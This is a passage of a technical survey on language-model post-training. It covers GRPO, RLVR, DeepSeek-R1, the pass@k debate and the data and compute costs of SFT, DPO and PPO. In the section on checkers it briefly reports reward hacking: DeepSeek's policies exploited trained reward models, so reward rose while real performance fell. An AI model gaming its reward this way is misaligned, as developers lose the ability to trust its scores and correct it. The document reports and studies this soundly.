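Here $y_c$ includes both the reasoning and the final answer, and $\alpha$ was 1. After each round, the team sampled new solutions from the updated model, built new pairs and trained again, with the previous round's model as the reference model. The table compares the results on GSM8K's test questions.

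| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model | 55.6 |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5 |
| SFT on the model's own correct solutions | 65.2 |
| Standard DPO on the first round's pairs | 61.8 |
| DPO with the SFT term, round 1 | 73.1 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 |
| Round 4 | 81.6 |

Standard DPO did worse than SFT, and the chosen solutions became less likely during training, which the SFT term prevented. SFT alone made the wrong solutions almost as likely as the right ones, presumably because the two share much of their text. Sampling new solutions also helped. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised accuracy to only 74.8%, less than a second round with new solutions did.

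The scores are now outdated, but the cycle of sampling answers, checking them and updating the model is close to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning repeats this cycle thousands of times in much smaller steps.

### Group relative policy optimisation

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, the best-known algorithm for this kind of reinforcement learning. GRPO avoids PPO's value network, which is often about as large as the policy. The value network's predictions are especially hard to get right for long chains of thought, because the model may later contradict what it has written. GRPO instead compares several answers to the same question, as RLOO does, but measures each answer's reward against the average of the whole group.

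Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a mathematics question and two are correct. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. Subtracting the mean gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

Shao and colleagues also divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

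$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The division matters most when nearly all the answers in a group are correct or nearly all are wrong. If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be 0.88 before the division and 2.65 after it, so a rare success has a large effect.

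GRPO then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\left(f_{i,t}A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(f_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $n_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $f_{i,t}$ is the same probability ratio as in PPO. Dividing by length has a side effect. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty that it would in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so a model loses less by being wrong at length. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the formula without this division.

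Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so if a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one bad one, training makes all ten less likely. The method works because, over many samples, good steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Shao and colleagues got better results by scoring each step separately, but that requires a model that can judge steps.

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Apart from the KL penalty, the question then has no effect on the model. This is a problem for hard questions, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in only about 15% of groups of 16. At a success rate of 0.1%, the figure is below 2%.

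Some developers therefore filter out questions on which the answers are all right or all wrong, and sample more until the batch is full. One such method, DAPO, needs about three to six times as many samples per batch, according to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

### A checker instead of a reward model

The choice of GRPO is separate from the choice of reward. Shao and colleagues used GRPO with a trained reward model, much as in RLHF. RLVR replaces the reward model with a program that compares a mathematical answer with a stored one or runs code against test cases.

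DeepSeek chose such rules for reasoning tasks because its policies learned to exploit trained reward models during long runs. In one of its experiments with a model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. A program that compares two numbers does not score length or style, so a policy cannot exploit them to raise its reward.

It also suits fewer kinds of task. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because it could not easily check them, and writing tasks have no stored answer to check against. The checker doesn't assess the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution. DeepSeek's data included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, where a random guess is right at least an eighth of the time.

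### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained two main models from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base and published a version of the work in *Nature* later in 2025. For R1-Zero, it skipped SFT and applied GRPO directly to the base model. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, and rewarded only correctness and adherence to this format. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Voting over several chains raised it to 86.7%.

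The chains also grew steadily, although the reward did not favour length. Words associated with reflection, such as "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent after about step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as reasoning strategies emerging through training. However, it doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, when length and accuracy both jumped, so the longer limit may explain part of the late change. R1-Zero also built on what its base model had learned in pretraining. DeepSeek reports that the pretraining text contained many reasoning traces, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

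R1-Zero was awkward to use because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore used four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand chains, mostly from R1-Zero, which people and another model had rewritten in a conversational style.
2. GRPO on reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT of the base model on the 800,000 examples later used for distillation, which included about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
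4. GRPO with a checker for reasoning tasks and reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, to limit reward hacking.

The table gives scores after each stage. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
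| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Most of R1's advantage over R1-Zero is in following instructions and chatting. R1-Zero still scored higher on GPQA Diamond and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it got 88.1% to R1's 78.8%. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional assistant built from the same base model, scored 39.2% on AIME 2024, so the reasoning training roughly doubled the score.

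The rewriting in the first stage also affects how people should read R1's chains. They use "I" more often than R1-Zero's because DeepSeek preferred a first-person style. The company warns that this style mainly reflects its design choices and may cause users to trust the model too much.

### What pass@k measures

R1-Zero's rise on AIME doesn't show whether it learned to solve new problems. A model that solves every problem 15% of the time has the same average score as one that always solves the same 15% of problems, but the first can improve just by becoming more reliable. Pass@k distinguishes the two by giving the model $k$ attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds.

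If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then pass@k for that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$. A success rate of 1% gives a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. To reduce the role of chance, researchers usually sample $n$ answers, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

This is the probability that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ include at least one correct answer.

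Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each 10% of the time, and training produces a model that always solves the first and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%. But the trained model stays at 50% however many attempts it gets, while the base model overtakes it at seven attempts and approaches 100% as attempts increase.

### Evidence that training sharpens existing ability

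Yue and colleagues found this crossing in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models they started from usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5 7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with RLVR solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature to make its answers as varied as the base model's didn't close the gap.

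By contrast, a seven-billion-weight model distilled from R1's chains did better than its base model at every value of $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns from the teacher, while the RLVR of the time mostly selected patterns the base model already had.

In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition questions and tested it on 821 others of the same kind.

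| Training steps | Pass@1, training questions | Pass@1, test questions | Pass@256, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on test questions came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. After that, the model improved much more on the questions it was training on than on new ones, and pass@256 fell faster. By step 450, it had gone through the same 2,000 questions about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero went through its training questions 1.6 times. The later drop in pass@256 may therefore come from repeating a small dataset rather than from RLVR in general.

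Recent work supports the idea that short training mostly draws out ability the model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts, the original model solved all 29. But these problems were not especially hard for it, since 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded.

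*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that an even smaller intervention, fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's answer, could bring its performance close to that of the version trained with reinforcement learning. These openings work much like the prompt "Let's think step by step". *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed which answers the models gave but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally.

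### What pass@k can miss

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that pass@k at large k therefore mixes ability with chance.

Yue and colleagues tried to rule out lucky answers by reading the model's reasoning. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one correct chain of reasoning, and on AIME the figure was five of six. But one of the AIME solutions that they print as correct reaches the right answer by luck. The question asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds up the items as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel out, so it still gets the correct answer, 73.

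*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts to reduce the role of luck, but 32 attempts will usually miss an ability that appears once in 500. Another option is to have an AI judge check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audited this measure and found that its average difference from ordinary pass@k shrank from 19.7 points to 4.1 between two generations of models. It also found that raising the token limit could change pass@64 by more than fifty points, so results from studies with different limits aren't comparable.

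Programming tests are harder to pass by luck, and Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing there. Chance alone therefore can't explain their results.

An overall score can also hide gains, so a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. The model began to solve some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Training only on the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on easier problems could lower it.

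### Evidence that training adds ability

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL, a 2025 project that trained for much longer. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL presents evidence that prolonged reinforcement learning can uncover behaviour that the base model doesn't show even after extensive sampling. The long run in *Scaling Up RL* (2025) had several stages, and between them the developers added data, changed settings and reset parts of the training when progress stalled. The run also started from a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from R1, so some of the behaviour it uncovered may have come from R1.

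*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning at a much larger scale, on a model with a trillion weights. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper concludes that training first expands what the model can solve and then makes it more reliable within that range. Yet it also describes the early gains as patterns dormant since pretraining, which is close to the opposing view.

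Researchers usually can't tell whether a behaviour was absent from a real model before training or merely rare, so some use artificial tasks in which they control what the model has seen. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, a study from 2025, used Countdown puzzles, in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The experimenters removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, along with longer puzzles built on it. After training on the rest, Qwen2.5 1.5B still learned to use the missing pattern. The base model could write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget.

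Whether a model can combine skills in this way seems to depend on its earlier training. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that had learned the component skills separately gained new combinations from reinforcement learning, and the starting models didn't match them even with 512 attempts. When SFT had already taught the combinations, the starting model caught up within 32 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chained arithmetic problems, being able to solve each part wasn't enough. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement if SFT had included no chains, but if SFT had included two-part chains, it extended the skill to chains of three to five parts.

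*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. The chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts, so the problem will almost certainly appear unsolvable in a test that allows 256 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem 12% of the time. It can then solve a problem that was out of reach in practice without having learned any new kind of step.

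This also suggests a way around GRPO's lack of signal on very hard questions. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that had earned no reward on a hard search task began to solve it once the training data also included easier versions. However, more reliable steps won't help if the model can't find a plan. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning mostly made a model more reliable at carrying out solutions it already knew, while weak planning still limited it on unfamiliar problems.

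For someone choosing between two models, the number of attempts matters more than whether an ability counts as new. A user who asks once benefits from higher pass@1, but a developer who can generate hundreds of answers and check them automatically may do worse with the trained model if training has removed rare correct answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems the base model could solve and the trained model no longer can, alongside the final score.

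## What each method needs in data, computing and running cost

Sampling hundreds of answers to one question is expensive, and so is training a model to make a single answer more reliable. A fair comparison of the methods has to cover the data that people or other models prepare beforehand and the computing needed for training and for each answer.

The usual unit of computing is the GPU-hour, one graphics processor running for an hour. *Olmo 3* prices an hour on an H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, at $2. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) assumes the same price for its own GPUs and describes it as close to the 2026 median on-demand rate.

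### Demonstrations, pairs and checkable answers

SFT needs prompts with complete answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, and contractors wrote the answers. Language models now write most of the answers, and the datasets are much larger. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares Alpaca, a 2023 dataset of 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens, with OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 reasoning dataset of over a million examples and about 10 billion tokens. He considers model-written answers better than those most people can produce at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

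The developers trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model on 2.25 million examples at this stage. Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the reasoning in these examples. The examples cover far fewer than 2.25 million problems, because the developers kept up to 16 solutions to some of them.

DPO and the reward model in RLHF need preference pairs. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs. Olmo 3 Think used 200,000 pairs, and no person or model had to judge the answers because the developers always marked the larger Qwen model's answer as chosen.

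Reinforcement learning needs prompts and a way to score the policy's answers. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts at this stage and Olmo 3 Think used 104,869. For about four-fifths of the Olmo prompts, a program can score the answer, including by checking that it follows instructions such as a word limit. A language model judges answers to the rest, which are general chat prompts.

Prompts with checkable answers take some preparation. Many of the programming problems had no usable tests, so the Olmo developers had models rewrite each problem, solve it and write tests. They kept a problem only if the solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and they removed any tests that the solution failed. For the smaller Think model, they also generated eight answers to each prompt and removed prompts that the model already solved more than 62.5% of the time.

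Chain-of-thought prompting needs no training data, and at most a few worked examples.

These counts are a poor guide to cost. A reinforcement-learning prompt may be one line long, but the policy generates several long answers to it and may generate more on later passes through the data. A preference pair is expensive if a person has to judge it, but cheap otherwise.

### What a preference label costs

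Lambert estimates that a human preference costs at least a dollar in 2026, and that the price can exceed $10 per prompt. At $1 to $10 each, human labels for 200,000 pairs would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. AI labels, at less than a cent each, would cost under $2,000.

Much of the cost of preference pairs comes from the time annotators spend reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two answers. At an illustrative wage of $20 an hour, that is $2.33 per pair before any overheads. When annotators also marked the passages they liked and disliked, they took only slightly longer, at 455 seconds. A language model then rewrote each disliked passage, and the original and rewritten versions formed another pair. This produced an average of 10.4 pairs per item, or one for every 44 seconds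 of annotator time, although the extra pairs depend on the rewrites being better than the originals.

Short texts are much cheaper to judge. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports costs of about 8 cents per label for people to classify TikTok comments as hateful or not, and about a tenth of a cent for GPT-5.2. A price per label is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the annotator had to read.

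Developers who buy human preferences from a specialist company also have to plan around its schedule. Lambert describes a smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers data weekly for six weeks. Buyers spend the first weeks settling the instructions, and they usually discard more of the early data than of later data. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, they may have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from a model they no longer trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a finished model.

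Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing for leading models in 2024. This ratio is probably too high, because they count all the revenue of the main labelling companies, whatever customers used the labels for, but only the computing cost of final training runs, leaving out experiments and failed runs. They also estimate that the 140,000 reinforcement-learning examples behind MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, would cost $14 million at $100 each, against $500,000 for computing. The $14 million is what it might cost to have people make the data from scratch, but developers can often take such problems from public collections, as Olmo 3's developers did.

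Developers can build some preference pairs without any judge, such as pairs of right and wrong solutions in mathematics. Lambert gives another example, in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with the letter g. The developer runs the prompt once as written and once without the letter rule, then pairs both poems with the full prompt. The poem that follows the rule becomes the chosen answer and the other becomes the rejected one. This works for rules that a program can check, but not for deciding which of two poems is better.

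### Which pairs are worth labelling

Generating another answer usually costs far less than having a person read it. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore proposes generating many answers to each prompt and paying for labels only on the most informative pairs.

They measure success by how far DPO's policy falls short of the best possible value of reward minus the KL penalty. With enough labelled pairs, and under assumptions about the model and data, they prove that the shortfall is at most

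$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\left(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs and $C$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the selected pairs reveal about each possible direction of change in the weights, and $I$ describes how much each direction affects the policy's answers. The dagger marks a form of matrix inverse, and "tr" means the sum of the diagonal entries. They also prove a lower bound with the same trace, so no other way of learning from the same pairs could do fundamentally better.

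A simple case shows what the formula rewards. Suppose a model can change in only two ways, in accuracy and in tone, and accuracy matters four times as much. Each pair differs in just one of them, and a share $p$ of the labels goes to accuracy. The trace is then

$$\frac{4}{p} + \frac{1}{1-p}$$

An even split gives 10. Using two-thirds of the labels for accuracy gives 9, the lowest possible value, so the developer needs 10% fewer labels for the same guarantee. Using 90% for accuracy gives 14.4, which is worse than the even split because the model learns too little about tone.

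The ideal selection of pairs depends on the final policy, which doesn't exist until training is finished. In simulations, Han and colleagues got almost the same results by calculating the selection from the reference model instead. Concentrating on the answers that the reference model was most likely to give did badly. In tests on real language models, they chose 80,400 of the 160,800 pairs in a public dialogue dataset and trained Pythia 2.8B on them. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the trained model's answers beat the dataset's own more often than those of a model trained on an arbitrary half of the pairs did. Pythia is a small, old model, so the saving for a current one is unknown.

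Another approach divides the labelling between people and models. *RLTHF* (2025) argues that the examples that are difficult for an AI judge are often the most valuable for adapting a model to a specialised task, and directs human effort to them. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses about a hundredth of the original human labels to train a small classifier on the model's internal activations, then has the classifier label the other pairs. In 250 comparisons, human judges preferred the model trained on these labels with IPO, a variant of DPO, over one trained on all 50,000 original labels 76.2% of the time. This surprising result may be due as much to errors in the original labels as to the classifier. DPO was more sensitive than IPO to the classifier's mistakes.

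### Whether pairs should come from the current model

Public preference datasets usually contain answers from many different models. Developers can instead sample both answers in each pair from the model they are training, but they then need new answers and labels whenever the model changes much. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that this on-policy data is worth the extra cost for some models but harms others.

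One study ran DPO on three models, using either the answers in UltraFeedback or the model's own answers to the same prompts. The same AI preference model labelled both sets. The results were measured as length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0. Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 24.6% to 27.7% with the UltraFeedback answers and to 34.0% with its own. Zephyr 7B, which had been through SFT only, rose from 8.1% to 20.8% with the UltraFeedback answers and to 13.7% with its own. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, barely changed with the UltraFeedback answers and lost 1.6 points with its own.

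A second round of training reversed the result for Zephyr. After a first round on public answers, another round on public answers added 3.0 points, while a round on Zephyr's own answers added 12.5.

Sun and colleagues suggest that a model first needs varied answers, to learn what the judge prefers across a wide range of text, and later needs good answers close to its own. A model that writes poorly can't supply the variety. Their results fit this explanation, but they partly inferred the change between stages from the same kind of results it is meant to explain. They also propose a test for which stage a model has reached. This suggests that a developer with a small budget is better off starting with an existing dataset and saving new labels for a model that already writes reasonably well.

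Preference pairs from other models can still help late in training if the two answers in each pair differ enough, as they did in Olmo 3 Think's Qwen pairs.

### Networks in memory and work per prompt

The amount of computing needed for training depends on how many networks the method uses and how often each one processes an answer. A forward pass runs text through a network to get its predictions. A backward pass works out how each weight should change, and takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Training on one answer therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes.

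SFT runs one forward and one backward pass per answer. DPO does this for both answers in a pair and also runs each through the reference model. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, DPO takes the computation of eight forward passes per pair. The reference model never changes, so a developer can run it over the whole dataset once, save the results and remove it from memory.

PPO starts by generating an answer, which takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass over it. The reward, reference and value networks each run a forward pass over the answer, and then the policy and value networks both train on it, which takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes for each network. If all four networks are the same size, the total is equivalent to about ten forward passes. GRPO with a program as the checker has no reward or value network, so each answer takes about four, or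 five with a reference model. But GRPO needs a group of answers to every prompt, and a group of eight takes about 32, or 40 with a reference model.

Memory use depends mainly on how many networks are being trained. Training a network with Adam, the usual training algorithm, takes about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient and some running averages. A frozen network needs only about two bytes per weight. The table applies these rules of thumb to a model with 32 billion weights.

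| Method | Data | Networks (trained + frozen) | Memory | Forward passes per prompt | Effect on each query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with answers | 1 + 0 | 512 GB | 3 | Depends on the example answers |
| DPO | Preference pairs | 1 + 1 | 576 GB | 8 | No extra step, but length may change |
| RLHF with PPO | Preference pairs, then prompts | 2 + 2 | 1,152 GB | 10 | No extra step, but length may change |
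| RLVR with GRPO, eight answers | Prompts with checkable answers | 1 + 0 or 1 | 512 or 576 GB | 32 or 40 | Often a long chain of thought |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | None, or a few examples | None | No training | 0 | Longer prompt and answer |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a model of this size needs at least seven for SFT and 15 for PPO. The real numbers are higher because training also stores intermediate results, and online methods keep extra copies of the policy for generating answers. PPO's figures also exclude training the reward model beforehand. PPO needs less memory when the reward and value networks are far smaller than the policy, as they were for InstructGPT's largest model.

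### Why generating answers dominates online training

Counting only arithmetic operations understates how long online training takes. A model training on a finished answer can process all its tokens at once. In online training, the model must first generate the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Answers in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning averaged 14,628 tokens, so generating one of that length took over 14,000 runs of the network in sequence.

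Each of those runs has to read the network's weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them. Generating many answers together is more efficient because they share each reading, but the chips still spend most of their time moving data. In a benchmark that *Olmo 3* reports, GPUs generating answers used 43% of their memory bandwidth and 1% of their arithmetic capacity. Pretraining the 32-billion-weight model used about 41% of arithmetic capacity.

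For this model's reinforcement learning, the developers accordingly used 20 of 28 eight-GPU machines only to generate answers. The other eight updated the policy and spent three-quarters of their time waiting for answers. Excluding idle time, generation took about ten times as much computing as training by these figures, although *Olmo 3* itself gives a ratio of about five. For the seven-billion-weight model, the ratio was about 14.

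Uneven answer lengths also waste computing. If a batch has to finish before the next one starts, a GPU that completes a short answer sits idle until the longest one is done. With an average of 14,628 tokens and a limit of about 32,000, this would have wasted up to 54% of the computing. The developers instead started a new answer as soon as any other finished. They also updated the policy's weights while answers were still in progress, so the beginning of an answer could come from a slightly older version than its end. These changes and other software improvements raised generation from 881 to 2,949 tokens per second on one machine. A repeat of the smaller model's training run took six days instead of 15.

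The answers for DPO also have to be generated, but only once. A developer can reuse the same pairs in every run while trying different settings, or download pairs that another group has already paid for. In online training, every run has to generate new answers.

### What published training runs cost

Training stages can differ widely in computing cost, as Olmo 3 shows. For SFT, the developers of the 32-billion-weight Think model tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. That comes to 36,864 GPU-hours, or about $74,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Each DPO job used 64 GPUs, and a full set of learning rates took about 18 hours, so a single job used at most about 1,152 GPU-hours, or $2,300.

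The first reinforcement learning runs took about five days, at least one of which the developers lost to technical problems. After releasing the model, they continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to produce Olmo 3.1 Think. This extension used 112,896 GPU-hours and cost about $226,000, roughly three times as much as the whole SFT sweep and at least 98 times as much as one DPO job. The scores were still improving when the developers ran out of computing and stopped.

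DPO's figure is low partly because its dataset was small. The SFT runs went through more than two million examples twice, while the DPO runs went through at most 200,000 pairs once. The reinforcement learning run was expensive mainly because the model generated long answers, so a conversational model with short answers would cost much less to train this way.

DeepSeek's published figures are of the same order. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, and training R1 took about 80 more hours on the same GPUs. Creating the SFT data took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $295,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes earlier experiments on a smaller model and the training of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which cost $5.6 million by the same kind of calculation. The $295,000 is about 5% of the two amounts combined.

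Small models can be much cheaper to train. DeepScaleR applied reinforcement learning to a model distilled from R1. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists its training at 3,800 hours on older A100 GPUs and about $4,500. Another such project, Open-RS3, used 96 hours on a cheaper GPU.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing for SFT and 60 for reinforcement learning. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day. Together, the two stages used less than 2% of the 3,640 petaflop/s-days needed to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI used this small share to argue that its procedure mostly unlocked abilities the model already had.

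That share has since risen, at least for reasoning models. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days between the start of Olmo 3 32B's training and the evaluation of its first Think model. The later extension took the equivalent of another 4.6 days on the full cluster of 1,024 GPUs, bringing post-training to about 29% of pretraining time. Elapsed days include restarts and testing, so this figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's count of operations. But the gap is too large to be explained by the different measures alone, so OpenAI's argument doesn't apply to these models.

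A new developer would also spend more than the price of a successful run. Olmo's developers had to repeat each stage with different settings, because there is little theory for predicting which will work. Evaluating reasoning models takes a lot of computing too, since they write long answers to every test question. Evaluation used 10–20% of the computing budget during work on the seven-billion-weight recipe.

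### Paying for reasoning at every query

After training, the cost of an answer depends mostly on its length. RLHF and DPO add no extra step when a user sends a request, but they can make a model more expensive to run by lengthening its answers. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, one round of DPO on public answers more than doubled the average length of Zephyr's answers, and a second round on its own answers brought the average to three times the original.

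Chain-of-thought prompting lengthens both the prompt and the answer. The prompt is cheaper because the network can process all its tokens at once, and a service can cache the result if every request includes the same examples. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* reports using 75.1 billion tokens from DeepSeek's models, all but 1.41 billion of them cached. At list prices, they cost about $3,300, or less than 5 cents per million tokens. The model has to generate new reasoning for each question, so caching can't reduce that cost in the same way.

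Whether to prompt for reasoning or pay for training depends on the number of queries. If training costs $T$ and removes the need for $s$ extra tokens in each answer, and each generated token costs $c$, the two options cost the same after

$$N = \frac{T}{c\,s}$$

queries. Olmo 3's benchmark gives a rough value for $c$. A machine that generates 2,949 tokens per second and costs $16 an hour, at $2 for each of its eight GPUs, produces a million tokens for about $1.50.

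Suppose a step-by-step prompt adds 500 tokens to the average answer, at an extra cost of $750 per million queries. Suppose also that one DPO job of the size Olmo 3 used, at $2,304, would make the model's short answers just as good. If the preference pairs are free, training pays for itself after about 3.1 million queries. If an AI judge labels 200,000 pairs at a cent each, it takes 5.7 million queries. If humans label them at a dollar each, it takes about 270 million, and almost all of the cost is labels.

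The calculation's weakest assumption is that training could make short answers as good as those with written steps. In arithmetic, DPO may not make up for the loss of those steps. On common-sense or reading questions, the steps help little, so a developer could remove the prompt without any training and save the money. The calculation matters most for tasks between these extremes, which a developer can identify only by testing the product's own questions.

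Cheaper GPUs would not change the 3.1 million figure, because their price affects training and generation equally. Faster generation would make each query cheaper, which would raise the figure and favour prompting. Cheaper GPUs don't lower the price of human labels, so training on human preferences becomes relatively more expensive as computing prices fall.

Training a model to reason does not offer the same trade-off, because the developer pays for both the training and the longer answers. At $1.50 per million tokens, an answer of 14,628 tokens costs about 2.2 cents. About ten million such answers would cost as much as the 21-day extension of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. A service with a million queries a day would reach that cost in under two weeks, although everyday questions probably need shorter reasoning than the training problems did. Voting among forty chains of 700 tokens each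 would cost 4.2 cents, nearly twice as much as the single long answer.

Long reasoning also keeps the user waiting. This is partly why Olmo's developers made the separate Instruct model, since most everyday requests are for things like advice or information, and a quick, short answer is often enough.

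## What controlled comparisons show about capabilities

Online reinforcement learning costs far more than a single DPO run, so a developer needs to know how much better the resulting model is. Controlled comparisons test this by starting from the same model, keeping the data as similar as possible and changing the method. Published scores for finished models don't isolate the method's effect, because those models usually differ in their base model and data as well.

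In 2024, the argument was mostly about PPO and DPO. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) showed that when the preference pairs have poor coverage, DPO can favour an answer that the reference model never gives and that PPO's KL penalty would rule out. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison and colleagues tried to separate the effects of data, training procedure and loss function. Li (2026) points out in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that each study covered only two or three algorithms.

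PPO and ordinary DPO also differ in three ways at once: their loss function, whether they use a separate reward model, and whether the model learns from its own latest answers. Later experiments varied these separately, mostly on models with fewer than ten billion weights.

### Sampling answers before or during training

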